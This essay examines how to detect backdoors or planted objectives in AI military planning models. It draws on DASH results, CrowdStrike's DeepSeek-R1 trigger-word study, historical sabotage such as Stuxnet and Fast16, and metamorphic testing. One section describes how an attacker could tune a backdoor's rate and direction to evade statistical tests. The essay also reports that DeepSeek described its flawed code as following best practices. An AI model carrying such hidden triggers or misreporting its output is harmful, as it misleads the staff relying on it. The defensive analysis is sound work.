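*Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*, an article on the US military's media service, DVIDS, reports that in DASH 3 the best tool's courses of action were viable and tactically valid 97% of the time, compared with 48% for those that people wrote. Breaking Defense (2026) contrasted this with the subtle errors in other recent Air Force tests. The 97% is an initial result for only the best of seven teams' tools. The simulation also couldn't fully include weather, so the organisers added effects such as a closed airfield by hand. The kind of mistake that General Claude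 described in DASH 2 may therefore have had fewer chances to occur.

Researchers have measured flaws in computer code on a larger scale because code is easier to grade. *CIPHER* (2026) tested seven models on writing cryptographic code, which protects secrets. The share of answers with at least one vulnerability ranged from 56.0% to 89.1% across the models. Asking for secure code helped only a little. DeepSeek Coder's rate was 81.7% when the prompt steered it towards insecure code, 76.1% with a neutral prompt, and 73.3% when the prompt asked for secure code.

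| Product | Share with a flaw |
|---|---|
| Weapon recommendations, one DASH 2 tool | 30% |
| The same, with one change to the algorithm (estimate) | under 10% |
| Courses of action, best DASH 3 tool | 3% |
| Courses of action by people, DASH 3 | 52% |
| Cryptographic code, best of seven models | 56.0% |
| Cryptographic code, worst of seven models | 89.1% |

With a range this wide, no single flaw rate can be treated as normal for planning models. Each rate applies to one model doing one kind of task under one definition of a flaw. That definition is especially loose for plans. Ashley Nguyen, an Air Force lieutenant who took part in DASH 3, called some of the tools' outputs "about 80% solutions", and whether those all passed or all failed might depend on how strict the grader was. The DASH tasks were also small. The DASH 2 task was to find the best available weapon against an identified target,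 which is much less than planning the relief of a garrison.

An owner would have to measure the rate for its own model, and again after each update. The Air Force has part of what this requires. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* describes government-owned software that lets competing companies' applications run in a single test environment.

### Three marks that sabotage could leave

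If flaws are common, only their pattern can distinguish sabotage from error. A planted objective could leave three marks:

- **Dependence on a condition.** The flaws are much more frequent when something particular is present, such as the name of one port, than in otherwise similar plans without it.
- **A consistent direction of harm.** Ordinary flaws should fall in various directions, while planted ones keep helping the same party.
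- **Flaws the model can otherwise avoid.** The model gets the same kind of calculation right elsewhere, so ignorance doesn't explain the mistake.

Each mark requires a different comparison. A tester needs plans made with and without a condition to see whether the flaws depend on it. Judging direction requires deciding who gains from each flaw, which can be uncertain, as the ship report shows. Showing that a flaw was avoidable requires an equivalent problem that the same model solved correctly, such as the loading time at a neighbouring port with the same cranes.

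The DASH 2 tool that chose the wrong sensor for the weather would probably show only one of the three marks. Its mistakes depended on a condition, bad weather, but nothing suggests that they favoured anyone in particular. General Claude attributed them to a factor the developers had left out, in which case the tool could not have done better. A planning model would show all three marks if it overstated the loading time at one port, always by enough to rule out the sea route, and got every other port right.

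### What a few bad plans are worth as evidence

An invented example shows how much a flaw should raise a staff's suspicion. Suppose 10% of a clean model's plans are flawed, and half of those flaws happen to help the opponent. A tampered model makes the same mistakes, but when its trigger is present, 30% of its plans are flawed, and all the additional flaws help the opponent.

| Result of one plan | Clean model | Triggered model | Triggered ÷ clean |
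|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 90% | 70% | 0.78 |
| A flaw that doesn't help the opponent | 5% | 5% | 1 |
| A flaw that helps the opponent | 5% | 25% | 5 |

Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, gives the rest:

new odds of sabotage = old odds × the ratio for each plan seen

Suppose the staff initially sees a 1% chance that someone has tampered with the model and that the trigger is present, which is odds of 1 to 99. If each flaw that helps the opponent multiplies those odds by five, one such flaw raises the probability to about 4.8%, a second in the next plan raises it to about 20%, and a third in the plan after that raises it to about 56%.

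If a staff wrote three successive plans with errors in the opponent's favour, the probability that its model was sabotaged would thus be slightly above 50%. This would rarely happen, because even a triggered model produces three such plans in a row only 1.6% of the time (0.25³). Sound plans lower the probability. If three of twelve plans had such errors and the other nine were sound, it would be about 12%. People remember bad plans better than good ones, so a staff that relied on memory would probably overestimate the probability of sabotage.

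Nobody knows what the starting suspicion should be, and it strongly affects the result. Three flaws in a row raise a suspicion of 0.1% to only 11%, but raise one of 10% to 93%, so two officers who agree about every flaw could still disagree about whether to switch the model off. Matsuoka's review found no forensic confirmation of a learned backdoor in any released model, which is a reason to start low, though hidden attacks would leave the same record.

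The assumption that only half of ordinary flaws help the opponent is also generous. In war, one side's loss is usually the other's gain, so nearly every mistake in a plan helps the enemy a little. If 90% of a clean model's flaws did so, the ratio for one such flaw would fall from 5 to 3.2, and three in a row would raise a 1% suspicion to only about 25%. For a flaw's direction to be useful evidence, the staff would have to define it more narrowly, for example as whether the flaw pushes the plan towards one particular option the opponent would want.

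The calculation also treats each plan as independent, which overstates the evidence for sabotage. A sound model that has the wrong loading time for a port will repeat the error in every plan that uses the port. Three plans with the same wrong number may therefore contain only one mistake, in which case the estimated probability of sabotage should stay at about 4.8%.

### How many test plans it takes

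An owner who has a candidate trigger can do much better than wait for bad plans to turn up. It can ask for plans with the trigger and comparable plans without it, have experts mark the flaws without knowing which are which, and compare the two rates. The number of plans needed on each side is roughly

n = [1.645 √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.842 √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))]² / (b − a)²

Here *a* and *b* are the flaw rates without and with the trigger, and *m* is their average. The test looks only for a higher rate with the trigger; 1.645 sets a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a clean model, and 0.842 sets an 80% chance of catching a tampered one. Rates of 10% and 30% give an *n* of 49. Counting only the flaws that help the opponent, with rates of 5% and 25%, lowers *n* to 39. A staff college could grade that many plans in a few weeks if the plans were short.

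An owner who has no guess about the trigger can only compare the suspect model with a clean one on a broad set of prompts and hope that some contain the trigger. If a share *q* of the prompts contains it, the suspect's overall flaw rate rises from 10% to only 10% + 20% × *q*. The number of plans needed to detect this increase grows with 1/*q*².

| Share of test prompts that meet the trigger | Plans needed from each model |
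|---|---|
| All | 49 |
| 1 in 10 | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 100 | about 281,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 28 million |

In the last row, the suspect model's 28 million plans would include about 5,600 flaws beyond the 2.8 million ordinary ones. An officer checking one plan every ten minutes would need more than 2,000 working years to grade one model's plans.

Testing guessed triggers takes far fewer plans than enlarging the test. An owner could try 1,000 suspicious conditions with 49 plans each, for a total of 49,000 plans plus a shared comparison set with none of the conditions. At a 5% false-positive rate, about 50 harmless conditions would be flagged by chance, and the owner would have to retest them. This works only if the real trigger is on the list. A planning staff has an advantage in making that list because it knows which ports, units and crises would matter most to an opponent.

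These methods assume that sabotage introduces a flaw into the plan. They don't help against a model that only reorders acceptable options without stating anything false, because a grader would find no errors to count.

### Why a war supplies few comparable plans

Software can produce test plans very quickly. In DASH 2, two of the companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions in an hour, according to Henley. These covered about 20 problems, or some 300 solutions for each. The solutions to any one problem are not independent tests, because an error in how the tool interprets the problem may make most of them wrong in the same way. Experts also still have to judge them.

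A staff uses few plans in war, and they differ in mission, ground, weather, forces and time available. A fair comparison needs plans that differ only in whether the trigger is present. The most dangerous triggers make that nearly impossible because they coincide with the start of the war. If a model produces worse plans after a mobilisation, the cause could be a backdoor, but it could equally be that the staff is rushed, its intelligence is incomplete, and its requests are longer and contradict one another. The flaw rate from peacetime exercises is no longer a suitable baseline, and nobody has had time to measure a new one.

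Comparing the results of operations that the model recommended with the results of others would give the staff even weaker evidence than flaws do. A convoy that loses a fifth of its trucks on the coastal road may have followed a sabotaged plan, or the enemy may have guessed the route, or a drone may have happened to pass overhead. Nobody sees how the same supplies would have fared by rail. Suppose sound plans succeed 60% of the time and sabotaged ones 50%. By the formula above, an analyst would need the results of 305 operations of each kind to tell them apart, and all 610 would have to be comparable even though the enemy would be adapting throughout.

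The cause of even a single known error can remain in dispute. Sources briefed on preliminary findings about a strike on a school in Iran told CNN that US Central Command had created the target's coordinates from outdated intelligence, which did not show the school. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military missed a note that identified one of its targets as a school. When Air Force Times wrote about the case, those who had asked whether a person verified the target were still waiting for an official explanation. The case involved one set of coordinates, and investigators presumably had access to the file behind it. A failed operation is harder to explain because it involves many people's decisions, and some of those people will be dead or on the other side.

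### How an opponent could stay within the normal rate

An opponent can do the same calculations and plant a smaller effect. In the rows below, the clean model is the same as in the example, with 10% of plans flawed and 5% flawed in the opponent's favour, and only the trigger's effect changes. In every row, the tester knows the trigger.

| Flawed plans with the trigger | Of all plans, flawed in the opponent's favour | Extra plans in 100 that help the opponent | Test plans per side, counting every flaw | Test plans per side, counting only flaws that help the opponent |
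|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25% | 20 | 49 | 39 |
| 20% | 15% | 10 | 157 | 111 |
| 12% | 7% | 2 | about 3,000 | about 1,700 |
| 10% | 10% | 5 | no number is enough | 343 |

Going from 30% down to 12% reduces the damage the opponent does by nine-tenths and makes the test about sixty times as long. In the last row, the model makes no more mistakes than before, but every mistake now helps the opponent. A quality check that only counted flaws would pass this model however long it ran. Assessors who recorded who gained from each flaw could catch it with 343 plans on each side, provided they agreed in those judgments.

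The designers of Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, seem to have made a similar trade of less damage for more time. An opponent may make this trade without planning to. Several laboratory backdoors worked only about half the time, and a payload that fails half the time would produce the second row of the table instead of the first. Training a model to make mistakes at a chosen low rate and in a chosen direction would be harder, and none of the experiments described so far tested this.

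An opponent gives up less through restraint if only one plan matters to him. Two extra flawed plans in 100 would gain him little over a year of routine staff work. But an opponent who wants one brigade on one road needs only a single flaw at the right moment, and that flaw would raise a 1% suspicion of sabotage to only 4.8%. The odds of the flaw appearing in that particular plan would be poor, however. To improve them, he would have to plant a stronger effect, which testers could find more easily if they ever hit on the trigger.

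### Innocent errors that depend on a condition

Even a careful staff could also mistake ordinary errors for sabotage, because many ordinary errors appear only under certain conditions. The DASH 2 tools, for example, made errors about sensors in particular weather. Colonel John Ohlund, who led DASH 3, reported no hallucinations (confident false statements) in that work, but he still worried about language models that had not been trained on military jargon and acronyms, according to DVIDS. A model with that gap might do well on an army's plans and badly on a navy's. It might also do worse on minor harbours than on major ones, because there is so little reliable text about minor harbours.

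Ordinary mistakes can also consistently favour one opponent. If a staff's library holds old reports that underrate a country's air defences, every plan against that country will be too bold. The main test is therefore whether the model could have avoided the flaws with the information it had. In this example the library is the likely cause, because the model should plan properly once someone corrects the reports.

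### DeepSeek's code and politically sensitive words

All three marks seem to be present in CrowdStrike's November 2025 study of DeepSeek-R1, which found that the model wrote worse code when a prompt mentioned subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago* describes the design. CrowdStrike combined 50 coding tasks with 121 configurations of trigger words and ran each prompt five times, for a total of 30,250 tests. It scored every answer from 1 (secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable).

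Mentioning Tibet raised the share of vulnerable answers from 19% to 27.2%, a 43% increase that news reports often round to 50%. Cyber Daily gives a baseline of 16% for a Western competitor. Cyber Security News reports similar increases for mentions of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China, and of Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans.

Chance alone is a poor explanation for the difference. Each configuration covered 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable answers, compared with about 47 expected at the baseline rate. A few of the 121 configurations might stand out by luck, but it would be a strange coincidence if several of those involved groups that the Chinese government treats as enemies. The AI grader's 91% accuracy is a more serious worry. But if the grader made the same mistakes with and without the sensitive words, its errors would have made the difference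 look smaller. They could have created the difference only if the political words affected the grader as well.

The model could also write the same kind of code without the flaws. When CrowdStrike asked for code to process PayPal payments, the model wrote a secure version. When the request specified a financial institution based in Tibet, the code exposed secret values, handled users' data unsafely, and wasn't valid PHP, the requested language. The model still described the code as following PayPal's best practices. VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers* reports that the web application that lacked any login check in a politically sensitive setting had a working one when the researchers repeated the request for a neutral setting.

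The direction is also consistent, because the flawed code would go to people the Chinese government opposes. An investigator who relied only on the three marks might conclude that this was sabotage. CrowdStrike considers that unlikely and suspects that the flaws come from negative associations that political training may have given certain names. eSecurity Planet's *CrowdStrike Finds Bias Triggers That Weaken DeepSeek-R1 Code Safety* likewise describes the flaws as an emergent effect of political constraints in the model's training data, which could arise without anyone intending it.

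Some evidence favours this explanation. SecurityBrief UK reports that DeepSeek-R1 sometimes planned an answer to a sensitive request and then issued a short refusal instead. The raw open model, which has no outside filter, did this too, so the political training must have changed the weights. The invalid PHP also suggests an accident. A saboteur would want code that runs, because a victim would notice broken code and replace it before anyone could exploit it.

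The modest size of the effect is harder to interpret. Nearly three-quarters of the answers about Tibet were not vulnerable, whereas most deliberate laboratory backdoors with fixed triggers work almost every time. But an opponent trying to keep the flaw rate near normal would also choose a modest effect. Ordinary wording can also change a flaw rate by as much. In *CIPHER*, DeepSeek Coder's rate differed by 8.4 points between the best and worst prompts, although those prompts were about security, unlike a customer's location.

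CrowdStrike's explanation is more plausible, but the tests can't confirm it because they measured only what the model wrote. Either an accidental association or a weak backdoor could produce the same 68 vulnerable answers out of 250. A record of what DeepSeek trained the model on would help more than another 30,000 tests.

A planning staff that found a similar pattern would have to act before it knew the cause. If the model plans badly for one region by accident, officers can do that region's estimates by hand and keep using the model elsewhere. An opponent who planted the fault would know which plans are likely to be wrong, and may already have moved forces to exploit them. In that case, the staff would also have to review the plans it had already issued and assume that the model had other faults.

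## What past sabotage and tests with planted flaws show

Saboteurs have often tried to make damage look like bad luck or bad workmanship. None of the four operations below involved an AI model, but in each the victims noticed, or could have noticed, that something was wrong and had to work out why. A good disguise can probably last longer than these cases suggest, because all four came to light.

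| Operation | Target | When active | What the victims could see | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farewell | Soviet industry and armed forces | From 1982 | Machines and plant designs that failed | Americans who knew of it told the story |
| Fast16 | Nuclear weapon simulations, probably in Iran | Around 2005 | Simulated explosions with odd results | Researchers deciphered a stray copy in 2026 |
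| Stuxnet | Uranium centrifuges in Iran | 2007 to 2010 | Centrifuges that broke | An antivirus firm found the code that spread it |
| XZ Utils | Linux computers | Five weeks in 2024 | Slow logins | One engineer looked into the delay |

### Broken centrifuges at Natanz

Iran's plant at Natanz enriches uranium by spinning it, as a gas, at high speed in thousands of centrifuges. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes the model it used, the IR-1, as an obsolete design that Iran never managed to run reliably. Iran accepted constant breakages because it could build the machines faster than they failed. When one began to vibrate, a protection system isolated it from the others, and a grey dot appeared on a control-room screen. Grey dots were so familiar to operators that the plant let press photographers photograph them.

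Stuxnet, which is widely attributed to the United States and Israel, tampered with the industrial controllers at Natanz. Popular accounts say that it changed the centrifuges' speed while it replayed normal readings to the operators. Langner took the code apart and found that these features belong to two separate attacks:

- The earlier attack closed valves so that gas pressure built up inside the centrifuges. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop while the pressure rose.
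- The later attack, from 2009, changed the rotors' speed and replayed nothing. It suspended the controller's normal program, so any display that relied on the controller would have stopped updating. Rotor speed is normally constant, so a frozen number looked correct.

The speed attack was meant to raise the rotors from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions a minute for fifteen minutes. About a month later it slowed them almost to a stop and brought them back up, then repeated the cycle. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) calculated that the motors probably accelerated too slowly to reach the peak in fifteen minutes. The rotors would instead have reached between 79,000 and 83,000, where some might break and others survive. Scattered breakages like these are hard to connect to any single event.

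In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran removed and replaced about 1,000 centrifuges. United Nations cameras recorded workers carrying out many crates of broken equipment, as Warrick (2011) reported in *Iran's Natanz nuclear facility recovered quickly from Stuxnet cyberattack*. Officials close to the inspectors told Albright and colleagues that up to 10% of the machines could fail in an ordinary year. The plant had 8,692 installed at its peak, so about 430 could have failed in six months under ordinary conditions. The actual loss was more than twice that. This is suspicious, but one bad batch of parts could also have caused it.

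Albright and colleagues seriously considered whether badly made machines were to blame, because the damage was concentrated in one of the plant's three sections. They doubted it mainly because it didn't explain why the machines had taken so long to fail. They concluded only that Stuxnet was "a reasonable explanation". The problem was harder to see because production of enriched uranium rose while the centrifuges were being replaced. Similarly, a planning staff that judged its model by average performance could be reassured while the model failed on one kind of plan.

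By October 2011 the Institute for Science and International Security had dropped its earlier caution and wrote that Stuxnet "led to the destruction of about 1,000 centrifuges" (2011). It remained unsure about the earlier valve attack, even after analysts had the code. Its *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) estimated that this attack could destroy up to about 18% of the centrifuges in an affected group, and noted that up to 20% had crashed when the plant was starting up. The figures are close, but the institute added that incompetent operation could have caused the same crash rate. Finding the sabotage code therefore did not settle which failures it had caused. A military staff that found a backdoor in its planning model would face the same problem when reviewing its old plans.

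Stuxnet went undetected for about three years, and broken centrifuges do not seem to have given it away. The 2009 version copied itself between Windows computers using several previously unknown security holes, and VirusBlokAda, a small Belarusian antivirus company, found it in 2010. Iranian officials said their own vigilance had caught it, but Albright and colleagues could not establish when Iran learned of the attack. The earlier version had no spreading code and looked much like an ordinary project file for the controllers. Someone submitted a copy to VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning site, in 2007, but no antivirus company understood what it was.

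An implanted objective is more like the 2007 version. The owner installs the weights on purpose, so the objective doesn't have to spread by itself, and there is no conspicuous delivery code for an antivirus firm to find.

Langner also thinks the attackers limited the damage deliberately. They could have wrecked hundreds of centrifuges at once, but Iranian engineers would then have found the cause fairly easily. Iran also had about 5,000 spare machines in the summer of 2010, against about 4,000 in operation, so he doubts that destroying every running centrifuge would have delayed the programme any longer than wearing the machines out slowly did. The slow damage also made Iran's engineers doubt their own competence. Langner infers the attackers' motive from the design of the code, and no document from them confirms it.

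### Fast16 and the falsified simulations

Fast16 is a closer parallel to a planted goal because it only changed the numbers experts used to make decisions and damaged no equipment. It also had something very like a trigger and a payload.

The sabotage program fast16 dates from 2005. Security researchers learned its name from a stolen US National Security Agency tool that leaked in 2017, found a copy in 2019, and worked out what it did only in 2026, with the help of AI. Symantec's *Fast16* (2026) confirmed that the program tampered with LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, commercial software that engineers use to simulate crashes and explosions. It acted only when the user had chosen one of a few mathematical models for high explosives and the simulated material had passed a density of 30 grams per cubic centimetre. Uranium reaches that density only under the shock that sets off a nuclear weapon.

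From that point the program reduced the pressure that the simulation reported. In the LS-DYNA version, the reduction grew steadily with density and would have reached 99% at 60 grams per cubic centimetre. If the slope is a straight line, then for a density ρ between 30 and 60

reported pressure = true pressure × [1 − 0.99 × (ρ − 30) / 30]

At 31 grams the engineers would have seen about 97% of the true pressure, and at 33 grams about 90%. In *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, Albright told Zero Day that a cut of 1% to 5% would probably not have looked unusual. By the formula, the error stays within that range up to about 31.5 grams. Above that, a specialist had a growing chance of noticing a problem.

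The engineers using the simulation software may well have noticed the wrong results. Fast16's tampering code covers up to ten builds of the software, and its makers added support for one older build after they had covered a newer one. Symantec suggests that the users went back to an earlier version after seeing strange results, and that the attackers then added support for it. If so, the engineers noticed the problem but wrongly blamed the software version. Changing computers wouldn't have helped either, because Fast16 spread across the internal network and every infected machine gave the same wrong answer.

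How the engineers interpreted the numbers is uncertain. Zero Day describes a plan to make sound designs look like failures, which would waste time and lower morale. Symantec leaves open whether users saw false failures, false successes or just odd statistics. Its own test runs showed the uranium compressing more than it should have. Albright considers Iran the most likely target but can't exclude North Korea or Syria. There is no public evidence that the victims ever found the program.

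Fast16 is directly relevant to planning because Scale AI promises agents that test courses of action in thousands of simulations overnight. An opponent could bias one output of the simulator, only for operations above a certain size, without touching the planning model. The model would then reason soundly from false results and recommend the wrong plan, and a replacement model would do the same. Applying Fast16 to military wargames is an inference, and an attacker would need detailed knowledge of the simulator. But Fast16's makers apparently had that kind of knowledge about a secret weapons programme in 2005.

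### Faulty goods for Soviet buyers

The Farewell operation takes its name from the code name of Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel who gave French intelligence about 4,000 documents on Soviet theft of Western technology, including lists of what the KGB still wanted. In *Duping the Soviets*, published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Weiss (1996), who worked on technology policy at the White House, says that in January 1982 he proposed using the lists. American agencies would let Soviet collectors obtain the items they wanted, in versions that would appear genuine on arrival and fail later.

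According to Weiss, altered computer chips ended up in Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines went into a gas pipeline, and defective plans disrupted production at chemical plants and a tractor factory. The Pentagon added misleading information about stealth aircraft and space defence. Weiss writes that the programme "was never detected".

That claim deserves some caution because it comes from the man who proposed the operation, and he cites no Soviet records showing what engineers at those factories thought had gone wrong. The best-known story about the operation, that it caused a huge explosion in Siberia, is unproven and has even weaker support. A column in the Taipei Times (2004) attributed the explosion to CIA computer sabotage, and later retellings usually place it on the pipeline. Weiss mentions the turbines but no explosion, though a blast that large would have been an obvious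 thing to include.

Two features of the operation are relevant to planning models. First, the Soviet buyers picked the goods themselves through covert channels, so they had no supplier to question when something failed. A contractor who downloads a compressed model from an anonymous publisher is in a similar position. Second, Weiss expected to gain even if the KGB found out, because it would then distrust everything it had collected, including the genuine items.

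An opponent could exploit the same reaction without planting anything in a planning model. A credible rumour of a backdoor might be enough to make a staff drop a sound tool in the first week of a war. According to Zero Day, Stuxnet similarly left Iranian engineers suspicious of their own equipment after its discovery. A staff therefore needs some way to establish that a model is sound, as well as a way to detect tampering.

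### XZ Utils and the half-second delay

Someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful patches to XZ Utils in late 2021 and became one of its maintainers about a year later. In February 2024 this person released a version with a backdoor that affected remote logins on some Linux systems. The harmful code was disguised as test data, and the script that unpacked it was only in the release archive, so a volunteer who carefully read the public source repository would have missed the script.

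Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor about five weeks later while running unrelated performance tests. Logins to his test machine were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to the compression library and reported the backdoor publicly on 29 March, before most stable versions of Linux included the release.

Testing the logins would not have revealed the backdoor, because it ran only commands signed with the attacker's private key. The first construction by Goldwasser and colleagues uses a similar hidden signature check. People noticed the backdoor because its extra code took time to run.

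A backdoor in a model's weights would not slow the model down, because a language model does the same amount of arithmetic for each fragment of text whatever its weights are. A planted goal might still have side effects, such as the loss of accuracy in some of the driving models that Jiao and colleagues tested, but a staff would notice them only if it was already measuring the right thing. Freund knew precisely how long a login should take, but few staffs have a similarly precise expectation of how often their model should recommend the sea route.

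### How well reviewers find flaws that someone has planted

Accidents of this kind are a poor basis for a defence, so it matters how well reviewers catch deliberate errors. Medical journals have run the most useful tests of this, because a research paper, like a plan, argues from evidence to a recommendation, and no machine can check all of it.

In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports* (1998), Godlee, Gale and Martyn sent reviewers for the *British Medical Journal* a paper with eight planted weaknesses. The 221 who replied commented on two on average, and 16% found none. Hiding the paper's authors from the reviewers made no real difference. In *What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect, and Does Training Improve Their Ability to Detect Them?* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues gave several hundred reviewers three papers with nine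 major errors in each. The reviewers found about three per paper, and short training courses barely helped.

For *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues sent an invented study to reviewers at an emergency medicine journal. About two-thirds of them did not notice that the study's results failed to support its conclusions. This is the most worrying of the three findings for a planning staff, because a model with a planted goal could recommend a course of action that its own accurate analysis does not support.

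More reviewers would help. If each has a 30% chance of spotting a given flaw, three independent reviewers will all miss it 34% of the time (0.7³), and eight will all miss it about 6% of the time. Real reviewers aren't independent, though, because they tend to overlook the same things. The researchers in these experiments chose errors that a competent reader ought to find, but an opponent would choose the flaw that staff officers are least likely to question.

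Everyone in these experiments received a flawed paper, so the results don't show how often reviewers raise false alarms on sound work. A study of software review gives some idea. Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, hired 30 developers to review a small web application with known security flaws. None found every flaw, and more experienced reviewers were not reliably better. Those who reported more real flaws also reported more that did not exist. A planning staff told to look harder for sabotage should likewise expect more false alarms along with any additional sabotage it finds.

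Reviewers sometimes catch planted flaws. Wu and Lu (2021), of the University of Minnesota, sent a few deliberately flawed patches to the maintainers of the Linux kernel under false names. Their paper, *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software via Hypocrite Commits*, argued that such patches can get through. The kernel's advisory board later investigated and reported that maintainers had rejected or ignored every invalid patch. So few patches can't settle how reliably reviewers catch planted flaws, but they are a useful contrast to XZ Utils, where the attacker was one of the reviewers.

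AI systems have done much better than the journal reviewers on a more mechanical task. In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, competing systems searched widely used open-source programs into which the organisers had inserted flaws. Together they found 54 of the 70 inserted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, so finding a flaw did not show whether someone had put it there on purpose.

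The competition's success rate probably won't carry over to finding flaws in plans. A competing system could prove it had found a flaw by producing an input that made the program fail. An AI reviewer that objects to a loading time or the weight given to a risk has no such proof, so an officer would have to decide whether to trust the planning model or the reviewer.

### What can be run again

The engineers and researchers in these cases all had the advantage of repetition. Natanz ran the same process every day in many groups of identical machines. Freund could log in as often as he liked and time each attempt, and Symantec could run the same simulated explosion with and without Fast16 and compare the curves.

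Part of this advantage carries over to planning, since a staff that keeps the model and its inputs can rerun a request long after the battle. But the staff can't repeat the campaign with the other plan, so it lacks the kind of evidence that was easiest to get at Natanz, a count of failures that anyone could compare with a normal year.

Stuxnet's attacks could also be mild because they were repeated. If a centrifuge rotor survived one cycle, the next came a month later. An adversary interested in a single campaign gets no second attempt, and so has more reason to use a stronger payload, even at the risk that tests will expose it.

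The saboteurs also had to adapt as their targets changed. Langner points out that Iran later changed the number of centrifuges in each group, which would have made the valve attack useless, and Fast16's makers had to write new code for each build of the simulation software. A goal planted in a model's training data can't be adjusted this way once the model is in service. If the Pentagon replaces its models as often as it did in 2026, an opponent would have to plant the goal again in each new model or in something that every new model learns from.

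## Comparing plans across changed conditions and independent models

A staff can send its planning model the same request repeatedly, changing one detail each time. If the model recommends a road route when the request names one opponent and a sea route when it names another, and nothing in the military problem explains the switch, the staff has reason to investigate. It can also give the unchanged request to another company's model and compare the plans. Neither method requires finding a mistake in a plan, so both could catch a model that only reorders acceptable options, which a count of flaws would miss.

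### Changing one detail at a time

Software testers call the first method metamorphic testing. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) describes it as rewriting an input without changing its meaning and looking for rewrites that change the model's answer. With a planning model, the tester would keep the forces, distances, supplies and deadline the same, and change the opponent's name, the date, the theatre, or which side the staff is planning for.

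In a hypothetical test using the earlier example of the besieged garrison, the staff writes four versions of the request, all with the same loading capacity, distances and enemy gun ranges. It runs each version 50 times and counts how often the model recommends going by sea.

| | Real opponent named | Another opponent named |
|---|---|---|
| Real port named | 14 of 50 (28%) | 41 of 50 (82%) |
| Invented port name | 40 of 50 (80%) | 42 of 50 (84%) |

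Naming the real opponent cuts the share of sea recommendations by 54 percentage points when the port is real, but by only 4 when the port is invented. The other 50 points come from the combination of the two names. A better navy should have lowered the share with either port, and a bad reputation for the real port should have lowered it with either opponent. The staff would still have to repeat the test on other problems, because 50 runs of one request show only how the model handles that request.

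CrowdStrike used much the same design when it gave DeepSeek-R1 identical coding tasks for different customers, and so did Lamerton and Roger when they swapped politicians' names. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) is closer to military matters. It uses 79 crisis scenarios with blanks for two countries' names, and each type of crisis has versions with either country as the aggressor. The model must say which country acted more justifiably and, separately, which acted less justifiably. If it names the same country both times, the researchers discard the scenario, because the model is probably reacting to a word or to the order of the names. A staff could likewise ask which course of action is best and, in a separate run, which is worst. The scenarios measure blame, so it is an inference that the design would work for plans.

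### What can break the test

If the staff swaps one opponent for another, a sound model may change its recommendation for good military reasons, because the two countries have different navies, terrain and allies. In the table, the combined effect would be legitimate if the real opponent had missiles near the real port and the request did not mention them. The staff can reduce this problem by writing every relevant fact into the request, but it can't stop the model from using what it learned in training.

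Models also treat countries differently without sabotage. *It's the humans, not the data* traces such bias to post-training. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) asked models to choose between two countries' views of historical events. In one case involving the United States, naming the countries raised the share of "both are equally correct" answers from 9% to 73%. Instructions to avoid bias had limited and inconsistent effects, so a staff can't rely on them to fix this.

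Removing the names causes other problems. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) named the nations in its simulation after colours, which is useful for comparison but leaves out any trigger that is a real name. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) found that models gambled more when facing losses than when facing gains, but that this effect was weaker when scenarios used the language of diplomacy and border disputes. Across three crisis scenarios in English, the models chose to escalate only once in more than 700 valid decisions. A staff that rewrote a convoy as a commercial delivery, or swapped sides so that its own forces were losing ground, might therefore change even a sound model's recommendation.

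Changing the theatre is even harder. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) used five crises, including one between the United States and China over Taiwan and one between Greece and Turkey over Cypriot waters. These crises differ in much more than their names, so a difference between a model's answers could reflect geography rather than a planted objective.

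A backdoor with a combined trigger activates only when every part is present, so changing one name at a time can miss it if the tester starts from a request that contains none of the parts. Suppose an officer began with the invented port and the other opponent, where the model chose the sea 84% of the time. Changing one name at a time would give 82% and 80%, and the officer would conclude that nothing was wrong. An officer who began with the real request would see the share jump from 28% to at least 80% after changing either name.

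Haselhorst and colleagues built a backdoor that slanted policy advice only for federal employees. About half of their backdoor-related training examples contained a full trigger, and the rest were near misses.

Starting from the real request also saves work, since the staff can check 20 details with 20 changes. If they started from a neutral request, they would have to try 190 pairs of details and 1,140 sets of three. But the method works only if the request already contains the trigger, and before a war the staff may not have written such a request.

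*Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* suggests either removing or weakening the word that most influenced the answer, or collecting words from inputs that the model got wrong and inserting them into other inputs. A planning staff could similarly take place names from plans that looked odd and put them into requests that had produced good ones. The paper tested models that assign labels to texts, whereas a plan has no single label to check for changes. It also attributes changed answers to brittleness, shortcuts and spurious correlations, all of which occur in untampered models.

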